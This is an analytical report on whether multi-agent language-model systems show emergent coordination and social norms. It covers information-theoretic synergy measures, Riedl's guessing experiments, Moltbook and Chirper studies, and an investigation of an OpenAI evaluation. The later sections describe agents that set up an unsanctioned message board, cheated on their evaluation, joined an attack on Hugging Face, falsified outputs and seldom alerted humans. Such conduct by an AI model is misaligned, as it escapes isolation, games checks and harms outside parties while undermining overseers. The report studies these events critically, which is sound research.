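For the exclusive-or, the first two totals are zero, so if no part can be negative, *S* must be 1 bit. Most cases are less clear, because there are three equations for four unknowns. If the visitor asks whether the left door is unguarded, each position gives 0.311 bits and the two together give 0.811. The equations fix only the difference, *S* − *R* = 0.189. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) points out that established measures put the redundancy in such a case anywhere from 0 to 0.311 bits, which puts the synergy between 0.189 and 0.5.

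The two robots ignore each other, yet their positions have a full bit of synergy about whether both doors have a guard. Synergy can therefore come from the question an investigator asks, even when the agents are not linked.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for synergy in how a group changes over time. Ten language-model agents each guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. They didn't see each other's guesses or know how many agents there were.

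Riedl (2026), in a web summary with the same title, gives the example of a target of 55. If every agent guesses 5, the sum is 50, and if every agent guesses 6, it is 60. Agents that all reason alike will go back and forth between the two. To reach 55, some have to guess higher than others.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions:

- *Plain*: the prompt gave the rules and the agent's own history, and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range.
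- *Persona*: the prompt also gave the agent a short biography, such as that of a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music.
- *Persona and others*: the prompt also told the agent to think about what others might guess, consider their roles and complement the group.

The last prompt contains instructions for much of the behaviour the study was designed to detect, so agents that take on complementary roles after reading it may be following those instructions.

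### Subtracting the parts from the whole

Riedl's main test, the *practical criterion*, compares how well the group's state predicts its next state with how well the individual agents do:

score = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁).

Here *V*ₜ is the group's error in round *t*, the sum of the guesses minus the target. *X*ₖ,ₜ is agent *k*'s guess minus its equal share of the target, one tenth. Riedl reduced each value to "low" or "high" because the games were too short for finer categories.

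Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) introduced the criterion in *Reconciling emergences*. They call a property of a group *causally emergent* if it helps to predict the group's future in a way that no single part does, and prove that a positive score establishes this. A negative score is inconclusive, because the formula subtracts shared information once for every agent that has it. Suppose all ten agents alternate together between low and high guesses. The group's error predicts its next error perfectly, which provides 1 bit, but each agent's guess provides the same bit, so the score is 1 − 10 = −9.

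*Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) found that this can hide obvious coordination. Schools of ten real fish had an average score of −0.01. The formula had subtracted the information shared by all ten fish nine more times than it should have. When Sas and colleagues added it back, the score rose to 0.98.

Short records tend to inflate estimates of mutual information, so Riedl compared each group's results with those from shuffled copies of its record. One test swaps the guesses among the agents within each round. This keeps the group's error the same but removes individual patterns, such as one agent always guessing low, so it shows whether the result depends on lasting roles.

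The other test shuffles the order of events, and the paper describes the shuffle in two ways. According to the main text, it preserves each agent's own sequence but disrupts the alignment between agents. According to the appendix, it cuts the game into short blocks of rounds and reorders them for all agents at once, which keeps the agents aligned within each round but breaks up their individual sequences.

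The difference matters because agents can get a positive score without interacting. Suppose three agents each choose "high" or "low" by a coin flip and repeat that choice in the next round. The group counts as "high" if at least two agents chose "high". The group's state predicts its next state perfectly (1 bit), while each agent's choice gives only 0.19 bits about the group's next state, so the score is 1 − 3 × 0.19 = 0.43. In a longer game, the agents might usually repeat their choices and occasionally flip again. Shifting their records against each other would leave the score about the same, so this test would correctly find no coordination. Reordering blocks of rounds would lower the score, so the original record would wrongly appear to show coordination because the agents were slow to change.

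Riedl also repeated the analysis after removing trends over time, and after subtracting the behaviour of simple agents that all search for the number in the same fixed way. The typical score remained positive. A stricter baseline would use agents that respond to the feedback independently, with some random variation, since real agents differ even when they don't coordinate.

### Synergy, stability and success

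The typical score on the practical criterion was above the shuffled level in all three conditions (p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ for plain prompts, 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ for personas and 0.02 for the prompt about others). A second test, *emergence capacity*, takes two agents at a time and measures the synergy between their current guesses in predicting the pair's next guesses. At the 5% level, 37% of plain groups, 44% of persona groups and 18% of groups with the prompt about others passed this test.

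The prompt about others therefore produced the weakest statistical evidence of synergy on both tests. Riedl's web summary describes both measures as significantly elevated in that condition, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The ranking of the conditions also depends on the analysis. When Riedl sorted guesses into three categories and subtracted the simple agents' behaviour, only the groups with the prompt about others passed the capacity test (p = 0.025). When Riedl used three categories but removed only the time trends, the groups in the other two conditions passed and those with the prompt about others did not (p = 0.991).

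One of Riedl's checks used a measure that sets redundancy to the smaller of the two agents' individual contributions. Riedl considers this measure conservative because it tends to overestimate redundancy. Van Santen and colleagues show that it also tends to overestimate synergy. The data fix the difference between synergy and redundancy, so the measure that gives the most redundancy also gives the most synergy. For the unguarded left door, it gives 0.5 bits of synergy, the top of the range. The practical criterion avoids this problem because it doesn't require a definition of redundancy.

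The prompt about others had a clearer effect on stability. Riedl measured how well the guesses of three agents predicted the group's next error, then subtracted the same measure calculated on shuffled records. The result was not significantly different from zero with plain prompts (p = 0.974) or personas (p = 0.846), but was clearly positive with the prompt about others (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). Riedl interprets this as a change from a chaotic crowd to a stable collective.

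A group can behave regularly and still have a corrected value of zero. If a group strictly alternates between too high and too low, its next error is perfectly predictable. But cutting its record into blocks of two rounds and reordering them gives the same record again, so the correction subtracts the whole value. The plain groups may have been stuck in a regular cycle.

The stability Riedl found was also mostly redundancy. With the prompt about others, three agents predicted the next error about as well as the best two of them. Riedl compares this to a "mean field" in physics, where each particle responds to the average of all the others. The agents couldn't observe each other, so they aligned with the feedback they all received.

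Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions, so greater stability didn't noticeably help the groups find the number. Riedl then tested whether synergy and redundancy in the first ten rounds predicted success. Neither did on its own, but their product did, with a coefficient of 0.24 (p = 0.014). This means that one more unit of redundancy multiplies the effect of synergy on the odds of success by *e*^0.24, or about 1.27. The interaction fits the game, where agents have to pursue the same total but make different guesses. However, it is a correlation, and Riedl had to reweight the remaining groups because about 23% finished before the tenth round. Riedl also estimated how much the prompt about others raised success by increasing synergy, but the effect was not quite significant (p = 0.053).

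Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, with 100 groups per condition. The last column gives the p-value of the practical criterion when all of a model's groups are pooled.

| Model | Success: plain | Success: persona | Success: persona and others | Groups with lasting differences between agents | Pooled p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | 80–92% | 1.000 |
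| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | 68–86% | 0.015 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | 64–86% | 0.662 |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% | 89–97% | 0.0002 |

The smallest model's agents differed from each other in most groups but rarely found the number, so differences between agents are not enough to make their roles complementary. Gemini had the highest success rates, but its pooled result on the practical criterion was not significant. A separate test of its typical score was significant in two of the three conditions. All these models date from 2024 or 2025.

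### Six hundred groups and one group

Of the 600 GPT-4.1 groups, 21 (3.5%) passed the practical criterion individually at the 5% level, fewer than the 30 or so expected by chance if no group had any synergy. Yet the pooled test gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶.

Both results can be correct. Riedl pooled the groups with Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of all the p-values. If each of 600 groups had a p-value of 0.25, none would be close to significant on its own, but the pooled p-value would be about 10⁻¹⁷, because so many small deviations in the same direction are very unlikely to occur by chance.

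The pooled test therefore rejects the claim that all 600 groups behaved like their shuffled copies, but it can't show which groups differed, how many did, or whether the difference was large enough to matter. Pooling also accumulates any flaw in the comparison. If the shuffle slightly disadvantages every group, for example by breaking up the habits of individual agents, pooling 600 groups will turn that small error into an extremely small p-value.

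Someone who operates a single group of ten agents can conclude very little from this test. Nearly all of Riedl's groups failed it, and no more passed than would be expected from false alarms alone. The operator would need to run the same group many times or record a much longer game. The capacity test is more sensitive, but about two-thirds of the groups failed that too.

### What a group score can establish

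In October 2026, Riedl and Rosas argued in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that this kind of analysis should be the standard. Researchers often write of "emergence" when several agents together do better than one, but nobody can compare or properly dispute such claims without a common definition. Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. They answer the objection that simpler measures would be enough by noting that such measures often mix synergy with redundancy.

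The proposal is useful as a minimum requirement because researchers must specify the parts, the outcome being predicted and the baseline for comparison. It can't be the only requirement, because the coin-flipping guards meet it whenever the task is to cover both doors. Riedl and Rosas themselves warn that synergy in observed data doesn't identify a cause, and they recommend experiments to find one. They cite work on single language models in which disabling the most synergistic components harmed performance on complex tasks more than disabling redundant ones. The equivalent experiment for a group would be to replace one agent at a time.

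Very simple agents can produce group-level structure. In *Reconciling emergences*, ten simulated birds passed the practical criterion at moderate settings by following three fixed rules: fly towards the centre of the flock, avoid the nearest neighbour and match the direction of the others. *Disentangling high-order mechanisms and high-order behaviours in complex systems* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2022) gives an even simpler case, in which three robots share two doors. Each robot tries to avoid the doors the others choose. They can't all succeed, but suppose they never all choose the same door and every other combination is equally likely. The dependence among all three is then 0.415 bits, while the dependences within the three pairs add up to only 0.245 bits. Reactions between pairs of robots are enough to produce this difference.

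Pérez-Reche (2026) explains in *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* that units connected only to a shared environment can show the same kind of group dependence if an observer leaves the environment out of the analysis. The feedback in Riedl's game is such an environment, so the agents could show this dependence without reacting to each other. Pérez-Reche concludes that observations can't identify the mechanism behind the dependence without further assumptions, sufficiently detailed records of how the system changes, or interventions.

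A group score can therefore be evidence that the agents are coupled, either directly or through something they all respond to, but not that they model each other or share rules. Riedl likewise warns that synergy does not imply sophisticated cognition, since it also arises among simple learning agents. If a program replaced nine of the ten agents and produced the same feedback, the remaining agent could not tell. The agents also could not see whether others kept to their roles, so no agent could keep to its own role because the others did, or sanction an agent that did not.

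The agents may still have had models of each other, but the evidence for that is their written reasoning. Some Qwen3 agents reasoned that contradictory feedback might mean the others had changed their guesses. One GPT-4.1 agent considered that others might guess 4, 5, 7 or 8, but chose 6 as the most efficient guess. Such text doesn't show that thinking about the others changed the guess. An experimenter could test this by giving an agent the same history twice, telling it once that the others tend to guess high and once that they tend to guess low. An agent that uses a model of the others should guess lower in the first case.

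The prompt needs a similar control. Riedl assigned the prompts at random, which is good evidence that the prompt about others caused the greater stability. But that prompt also told agents to adjust their guesses to complement the group. A control prompt could tell agents to adjust their guesses by an amount that suits their persona, without mentioning other agents. If groups given this prompt became just as stable, thinking about others would not be needed to explain the effect.

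## What do large populations of deployed agents show?

Riedl's ten agents could not see each other's guesses, and a program controlled everything they learned. Agents in use on the internet can read thousands of messages from other agents, but researchers usually get only the records and cannot run experiments. Two sets of records from 2026 show very different behaviour. On the social network Moltbook, agents wrote millions of comments and seem to have changed very little in response to each other. During an evaluation at OpenAI, agents set up a message board without permission, where they divided up work, waited for each other's consent and took risks for one another.

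### Interaction without influence

On Moltbook, agents post in topic communities, comment on each other's posts and vote them up or down. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) studied about 290,000 posts and 1.8 million comments, from the site's launch in late January to 8 February 2026. They define *AI socialisation* as a change in an agent's observable behaviour caused by sustained interaction with other agents, rather than by outside events or the agent's own drift. Like the Fraunhofer definition, theirs requires an agent's behaviour to depend on others, but it doesn't require a model of them or a shared rule.

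Li and colleagues used a language model to turn each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings have similar lists. To measure the response to feedback, they took ten consecutive posts by an agent and picked out the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest. They then checked whether the agent's next ten posts moved towards the popular ones and away from the unpopular ones:

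net progress = (change in distance from unpopular posts) − (change in distance from popular posts).

Suppose an agent's popular posts are about poetry and its unpopular ones are about cryptocurrency. If its average post then moves 0.15 further from the cryptocurrency posts and 0.10 closer to the poetry posts, its net progress is 0.15 − (−0.10) = 0.25. The agent might have drifted towards poetry anyway, so Li and colleagues repeated the calculation with the scores shuffled among the ten posts. Net progress was centred on zero with both the real and the shuffled scores, so using the real scores made almost no difference.

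To measure how agents respond to partners, they compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. If the other agent's post had influenced the agent, the later posts should have been more similar to that post than the earlier ones were. As a baseline, they used random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on, which accounts for topics that everyone took up at once. Again they found practically no difference, a result they call "interaction without influence".

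These tests could miss some kinds of influence. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), which covers a longer record of the platform, reports that 54% of posts received no upvotes. When most of an agent's ten posts have the same score, the choice of the top and bottom three is largely arbitrary, and even an agent trying to win upvotes would have little feedback to use. The feedback test also needs at least 20 posts from an agent, but the average author in Li and colleagues' data wrote seven or eight. Two accounts wrote about 18% of the comments, so they may have strongly affected the partner test.

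The tests also measure only what agents write about and how they word it. An agent that stopped publishing passwords after a warning, but kept writing about computer security, would look unchanged.

### Do warnings change anything?

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, seem to have found more social behaviour on the same platform. They classified 18.4% of 39,026 posts as containing instructions, and sorted 5,712 comments by whether they expressed approval, disapproval or hostility. Replies to posts with instructions were more likely than other replies to warn against something, which Manik and Wang interpret as a sign that the agents regulate each other without human moderators. However, most replies were neutral, and approval was more common than disapproval.

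They sorted posts and replies by keywords. A post counted as an instruction if it contained "run", "should" or "how to", and a reply counted as a warning if it contained words such as "unsafe" or "risky". Under these rules, "You should never run unknown code" is an instruction, and the reply "Agreed, that's risky" is an objection to it. Some of the apparent disapproval may therefore have been agreement. Even genuine warnings may not depend on the group, because a fresh copy of the model might write the same warnings outside Moltbook.

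Even if every warning was real, the two studies don't conflict, because they measured different things. Manik and Wang measured what the replying agent wrote, and they say they don't know whether any agent carried out the instructions. Li and colleagues measured how agents responded to votes and how they changed after commenting on someone else's post. Neither study measured what agents did after their own posts received warnings. A researcher could test whether warnings change what agents post by replying with warnings to a random half of the posts that contain instructions and with neutral comments to the rest, then counting the instructions in each posting agent's next ten posts.

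There is reason to doubt that many authors noticed replies. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days. In 91.4% of threads with comments, the post's author never commented, and in 85.6% no comment received a reply. An author can read replies without answering them, but when one agent had commented on another, the second had commented on the first in only 3.3% of cases, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. Agents also rarely used downvotes, the easiest sanction available to them, giving only 1,084 across the 6.7 million comments.

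In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) come to the opposite conclusion about feedback. They followed 148,000 Moltbook agents for a month and report that agents respond strongly to upvotes. Among agents with the most karma, the platform's measure of popularity, about 60% of an agent's posts came after its most popular one. Of the agents whose content they compared, 71% wrote posts that matched their own profiles less well after their most popular post than before it.

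But an agent that ignores votes can produce both results. If it posts at a steady rate and its most popular post happens to come 40% of the way through its record, 60% of its posts will come afterwards. Among agents with average karma, that share was only about 35%. Feng and colleagues also found that agents' content moved away from their profiles during their first week anyway. They don't describe a comparison with shuffled votes like the one that makes Li and colleagues' test more convincing, despite its weaknesses.

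Automated posts that only created units of a digital token may have distorted the figures further. They made up 57.2% of Feng and colleagues' data, and 356,389 of them appeared on 9 February alone. An agent that wrote a popular post in early February and then began creating tokens would have posted more and moved away from its profile, even if the upvotes had no effect on it. Feng and colleagues don't say whether they excluded these posts from the analysis.

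The token posts provoked clearer disapproval than Manik and Wang's keywords could detect. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts that discussed them in communities devoted to other subjects, and 305 of these were complaints. One agent objected that "every other post" was spam and that there were no "actual conversations". Some complaints came from communities that had received no token posts. Objections from agents that are not directly affected are one feature of punishment that upholds a rule. Feng and colleagues don't report whether any agent stopped creating tokens because of the complaints.

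### A year on Chirper

Twelve days may be too short for agents to influence each other. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million posts that 32,000 agents made between April 2023 and May 2024 on Chirper.ai, an older social network for language-model agents. Each agent had a memory of its past posts and actions and chose whom to follow.

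Agents tended to follow others that already wrote about similar things. Sociologists call this *homophily*, and it makes influence hard to detect because two connected agents may be alike without having affected each other. Hashemi and Macy therefore tracked how the similarity between connected agents changed as their connection aged. Similarity rose about sixfold over a year. It also rose among 4,805 agents that started without a *backstory*, the description that gives an agent its personality, so similar backstories can't explain the increase.

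Hashemi and Macy are suitably cautious in calling this evidence "consistent with social influence". They don't report whether unconnected agents also grew more alike. If all the agents drifted towards the same few topics, connected pairs would grow more similar without influencing each other. A change in the underlying models could have the same effect. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Chirper ran its agents on a pool of different language models. Li and colleagues' comparison with random posts from the same day would help test these explanations, but nobody seems to have applied it to a full year of data.

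### Who steers the agents?

Agents on these platforms also respond to people. On Chirper, a person writes a short description of an agent, and the platform then runs the agent without further help. Moltbook's agents run on their owners' computers, usually through a program called OpenClaw, and a person has to verify each new agent by email and with a post on X. Owners can give their agents instructions at any time, and outsiders can't see those instructions. Feng and colleagues cite a study by Ning Li (2026) that used the timing of posts to separate human influence from autonomous activity. It found that people had started many of the events that made Moltbook famous. Some accounts may not use a language model to decide what to do. Zerhoudi and colleagues found one that had acted 58,995 times, typically with about a hundredth of a second between actions.

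Moltbook influences its agents' behaviour more than their owners do, at least in what outsiders can measure. Every 30 minutes, an OpenClaw agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook and works through it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found six changes in archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files from the 40 days they studied. Posting limits and new checklist steps immediately changed what agents did. General advice, such as to upvote good posts or stay on topic, had little effect until it became a step in the checklist.

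These changes work as a rough intervention test, since the instructions changed while the agents and their audience stayed much the same. They suggest that an agent on Moltbook comments because commenting is on its checklist. This may also explain why votes had so little influence, if agents were not voting based on what they liked. A rule that every agent gets from a central file is shared in a sense, but an agent can follow it without expecting anything of the others.

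### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks, intending to keep them isolated from each other. Some discovered they could leave messages in a system they could all access. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. The agents were mainly trying to cheat on the evaluation, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were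 copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had made a total of 1,188 posts on the board. Agents began to divide up the work, and one became a coordinator that sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had received a task from this coordinator, directly or through others.

The agents developed a few conventions to avoid getting in each other's way. An *owner* was responsible for a shared file or a line of work. Agents used HOLD to ask the others to leave something alone, and VETO to block a proposal. One agent wanted to email the person who owned a private dataset to request access, and first asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email because it would have manipulated a real person. The first agent noted the veto in its reasoning and gave up the plan. This is a clear example of the first Fraunhofer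 indicator, since the veto seems to have changed what the first agent did.

One agent also relied on precedent when deciding whether to break a team rule. The team had agreed that only agent B would write to a certain shared location, but B's file disappeared and B stopped answering. A teammate, D, had a copy but wondered whether breaking the rule would be worse than leaving the file missing. It recalled that another agent, C, had waited for a while in a similar emergency and then stepped in. D decided to do the same. It announced a countdown and, when nobody vetoed the plan, uploaded its copy. When B came back, it thanked D and said it would hold off writing.

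D's reasoning fits Leibo and colleagues' account of convention well. Their test would be to edit the record so that C kept waiting, and see whether D waits too. D also considered what the team wanted and gave others a chance to object, which suggests it had some model of them.

In another case, an agent announced a more consequential step and said it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it, but allowed only about 40 seconds. Nobody replied, and it went ahead. It had followed the procedure without giving others a realistic chance to object, either because it misjudged how often they read the board or because it had learned to announce its plans without learning why. Counting announcements and vetoes would not distinguish this agent from D.

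Agents also broke holds. One agent noticed that many others were ignoring a hold and decided to keep to it anyway. This is a reason to doubt that the agent was following a social norm, because by Bicchieri's definition people follow a social norm on condition that enough others do. The agent may instead have been obeying the word HOLD as it would obey an instruction from a user.

### A promise and a signature

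Some of the group's experiments could help other agents but would probably ruin the chances of the agent that ran them. One agent promised to run such an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. A second agent pressed it to go ahead, writing "please honor commit". The first agent reasoned that "continuity and fairness" favoured keeping its word and seems to have decided to do so, but the investigators could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

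The second agent treated the promise as binding, but it also argued that the first agent had nothing left to lose and that the result would help hundreds of others. Because all these reasons appeared in one message, nobody can tell how much the promise contributed. To find out, a researcher would need to send the same appeal to an agent that had promised nothing.

Commitments and vetoes are of little use if an agent can't tell who sent them. On 13 July, one agent reported that it had accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted response. Soon afterwards, a coordinating agent began signing its messages cryptographically. The sender publishes a key that anyone can use to check that later messages come from the same sender. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. One of them planned to sign only its most important approvals and acknowledgements,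 to make coordination more trustworthy.

Signatures let an agent build a reputation because they tie its actions to a lasting identity. But they are only useful if others check them, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### The five indicators in both cases

The table applies the Fraunhofer indicators to Moltbook and the message board. The last column gives another possible explanation of what happened on the message board.

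| Indicator | Moltbook | Message board | Another explanation for the message board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that change beliefs or commitments | No measurable effect of commenting on later posts | A veto stopped a plan, and agents took on assignments | Agents obey any text that reads like an instruction |
| Plans revised to fit others' intentions | Little sign, as few agents had exchanges | Agents chose tasks that others had not taken | Others stated their intentions, so there was little to infer |
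| Sanctions and reputation | Warnings and complaints, with no known effect | Pressure on reluctant agents, and signatures to protect identities | Agents that applied pressure wanted the results |
| Shared symbols or protocols | Recurring post formats in many communities | HOLD, VETO, mailboxes and signatures | Copies of one model invent the same things |
| Adaptation to norms nobody coded in | Complaints about token posts | Respect for owners, holds and precedent | Models learned teamwork from human text |

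The message board did better on every indicator, but the fourth needs the most care. Agents often understood messages that seem too short to make sense without context, perhaps because most of the agents were the same model working on similar tasks. Agents both copied and independently invented *mailboxes*, folders where others could leave messages for a particular agent. One agent created a mailbox on 9 July, and nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. A third agent later looked at an existing mailbox, described it in its reasoning as a new convention and made its own, which eventually held 124 entries.

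The second invention suggests that the model was already inclined to create mailboxes, like the copies that agree on a letter before they have met. The third agent did learn from another, but a mailbox also made messages easier to find on a crowded board, so it is partly a skill by Leibo and colleagues' definition. Only the arbitrary details, such as the folder's name, are good evidence of convention.

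### Why take a risk for strangers?

The agents that volunteered for risky experiments seem to be the best evidence against explaining their behaviour by private reward. But many of them believed they had already forfeited any chance of passing their own task, so they may have volunteered thinking they had little reward to lose. They were wrong, because OpenAI did not run the check they were worried about, but their choice depended on what they believed.

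Suppose an agent thinks it has a probability *p* of passing its own task and would give this up by volunteering. Let *B* be the number of other agents it expects to pass as a result, and *w* the value it puts on another agent's success compared with its own. It should volunteer if

*wB* > *p*.

An agent that cares only about its own score (*w* = 0) will refuse if it has any chance of passing and will be indifferent if it has none. When *B* is 2, an agent that thinks *p* is 0.01 will volunteer if *w* is above 0.005, while one that thinks *p* is 0.5 will volunteer only if *w* is above 0.25. So when an agent volunteers after concluding that its task is lost, this shows that something besides its own score affected the choice, but that could be a very slight concern for others.

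The agents' reasoning largely fits this picture. Recruiters looked for volunteers with little of their computing budget left. One agent with a very large budget hesitated, then concluded that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" and agreed. The agent that had first proposed one type of experiment also prepared to run it, but cancelled because the risk to its task seemed greater than the possible gain.

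Something other than concern for others could also take the place of *w*. One volunteer reasoned that it "should obey" the collective. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some cases. If that training used a global reward, helping the group could be a habit the agents learned because it raised a team score. A researcher could separate these explanations by varying what the agent believes about its own chances, who will benefit and whether a coordinator has asked.

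Most of the cooperation is easier to explain, because helping the group also served the agents' own interests. The investigators had an AI system label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, allowing more than one motive per agent. It found that 97 wanted information about how the evaluation was scored, which could help them with their own tasks, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group.

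Private reward does not easily explain why so few agents took advantage of the others. An agent could have worked only on its own task while encouraging others to do the work that benefited everyone. Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding of this kind, although a few agents stayed focused on their own tasks. Explicit trades, in which one agent helped another in return for the same help, were also rare. Agents often shared discoveries with no clear benefit to themselves.

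### How reliable is the account?

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and could read only a small part themselves. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise the rest, although copies of that model had taken part in the incident. They found that it made errors, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. They could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

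The records were fairly complete. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and traced 93 of them to the exact actions that produced them, and they estimate that the records covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. But about 7% of the transcripts contained output that agents had falsified, apparently in small tests. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published account, and it limited the investigators to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The investigators paraphrased other excerpts, so the wording is sometimes theirs rather than the agents'.

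Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the events with one condition changed. The investigators had no access to the internal model, and OpenAI has since deactivated it. The main evidence for why the agents acted is therefore what they wrote beforehand, but an agent may write that it is following a precedent when something else determines its choice. D's countdown and the vetoed email are good evidence that such behaviour occurred, but not of how common it was.

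### Why might the two cases differ?

Part of the difference comes from the methods. Li and colleagues averaged over a whole platform, which can hide a few agents that do influence each other. Wijk and colleagues looked for striking episodes in a group of agents that had all found the board. A similar search of Moltbook might also find good examples of cooperation.

The rest of this explanation is conjecture. Many agents on the message board had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others. On Moltbook, agents had nothing to accomplish together, so a post about poetry, for example, was no less useful if its author ignored the replies.

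The message board also gave agents a shared record that they had reason to search. D could look up what C had done. Moltbook keeps old posts too, but Zerhoudi and colleagues describe its agents as having no lasting memory between sessions, though Li and colleagues credit them with memory. When Li and colleagues asked on Moltbook for the most influential users or notable posts, only one of their 45 requests received a reply with valid recommendations. This is weak evidence that the agents had no common memory, because most posts on the platform go unanswered.

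Stakes may matter too. An agent on the message board could lose days of work if another agent overwrote a file, whereas an agent on Moltbook loses nothing by ignoring a comment. The models also differed. OpenAI's internal model was unusually persistent and newer than the models on Moltbook in February, and it may have had more training in teamwork. Researchers could separate these explanations by running the same model on a Moltbook-like platform, first without a common task and then with one, and testing each case with and without a shared record.

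### Social behaviour that does harm

The group with stronger signs of social behaviour also did more damage. The conventions that kept agents from overwriting each other's files also helped hundreds of them work on the attack. Signatures protected the group from impersonation, and appeals to fairness persuaded agents to serve an improper purpose. The Fraunhofer definition does not exclude this. A shared rule can harm people outside the group, as when pricing programs keep a price high or welfare agencies come to treat a citizen as high-risk.

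Other agents' behaviour also seems to have weakened the agents' reservations. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned that its task was impossible and that its peers were doing the same, and concluded, "We should continue." This resembles what Bicchieri calls a descriptive norm. Attention to others could also restrain agents, as the vetoed email shows.

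An evaluator has to ask what a group's rules require and whom they affect, separately from whether the agents follow them. The investigators searched all the transcripts for agents that thought about alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so. Another agent, which found an exposed private key, posted a call for urgent containment on the message board.
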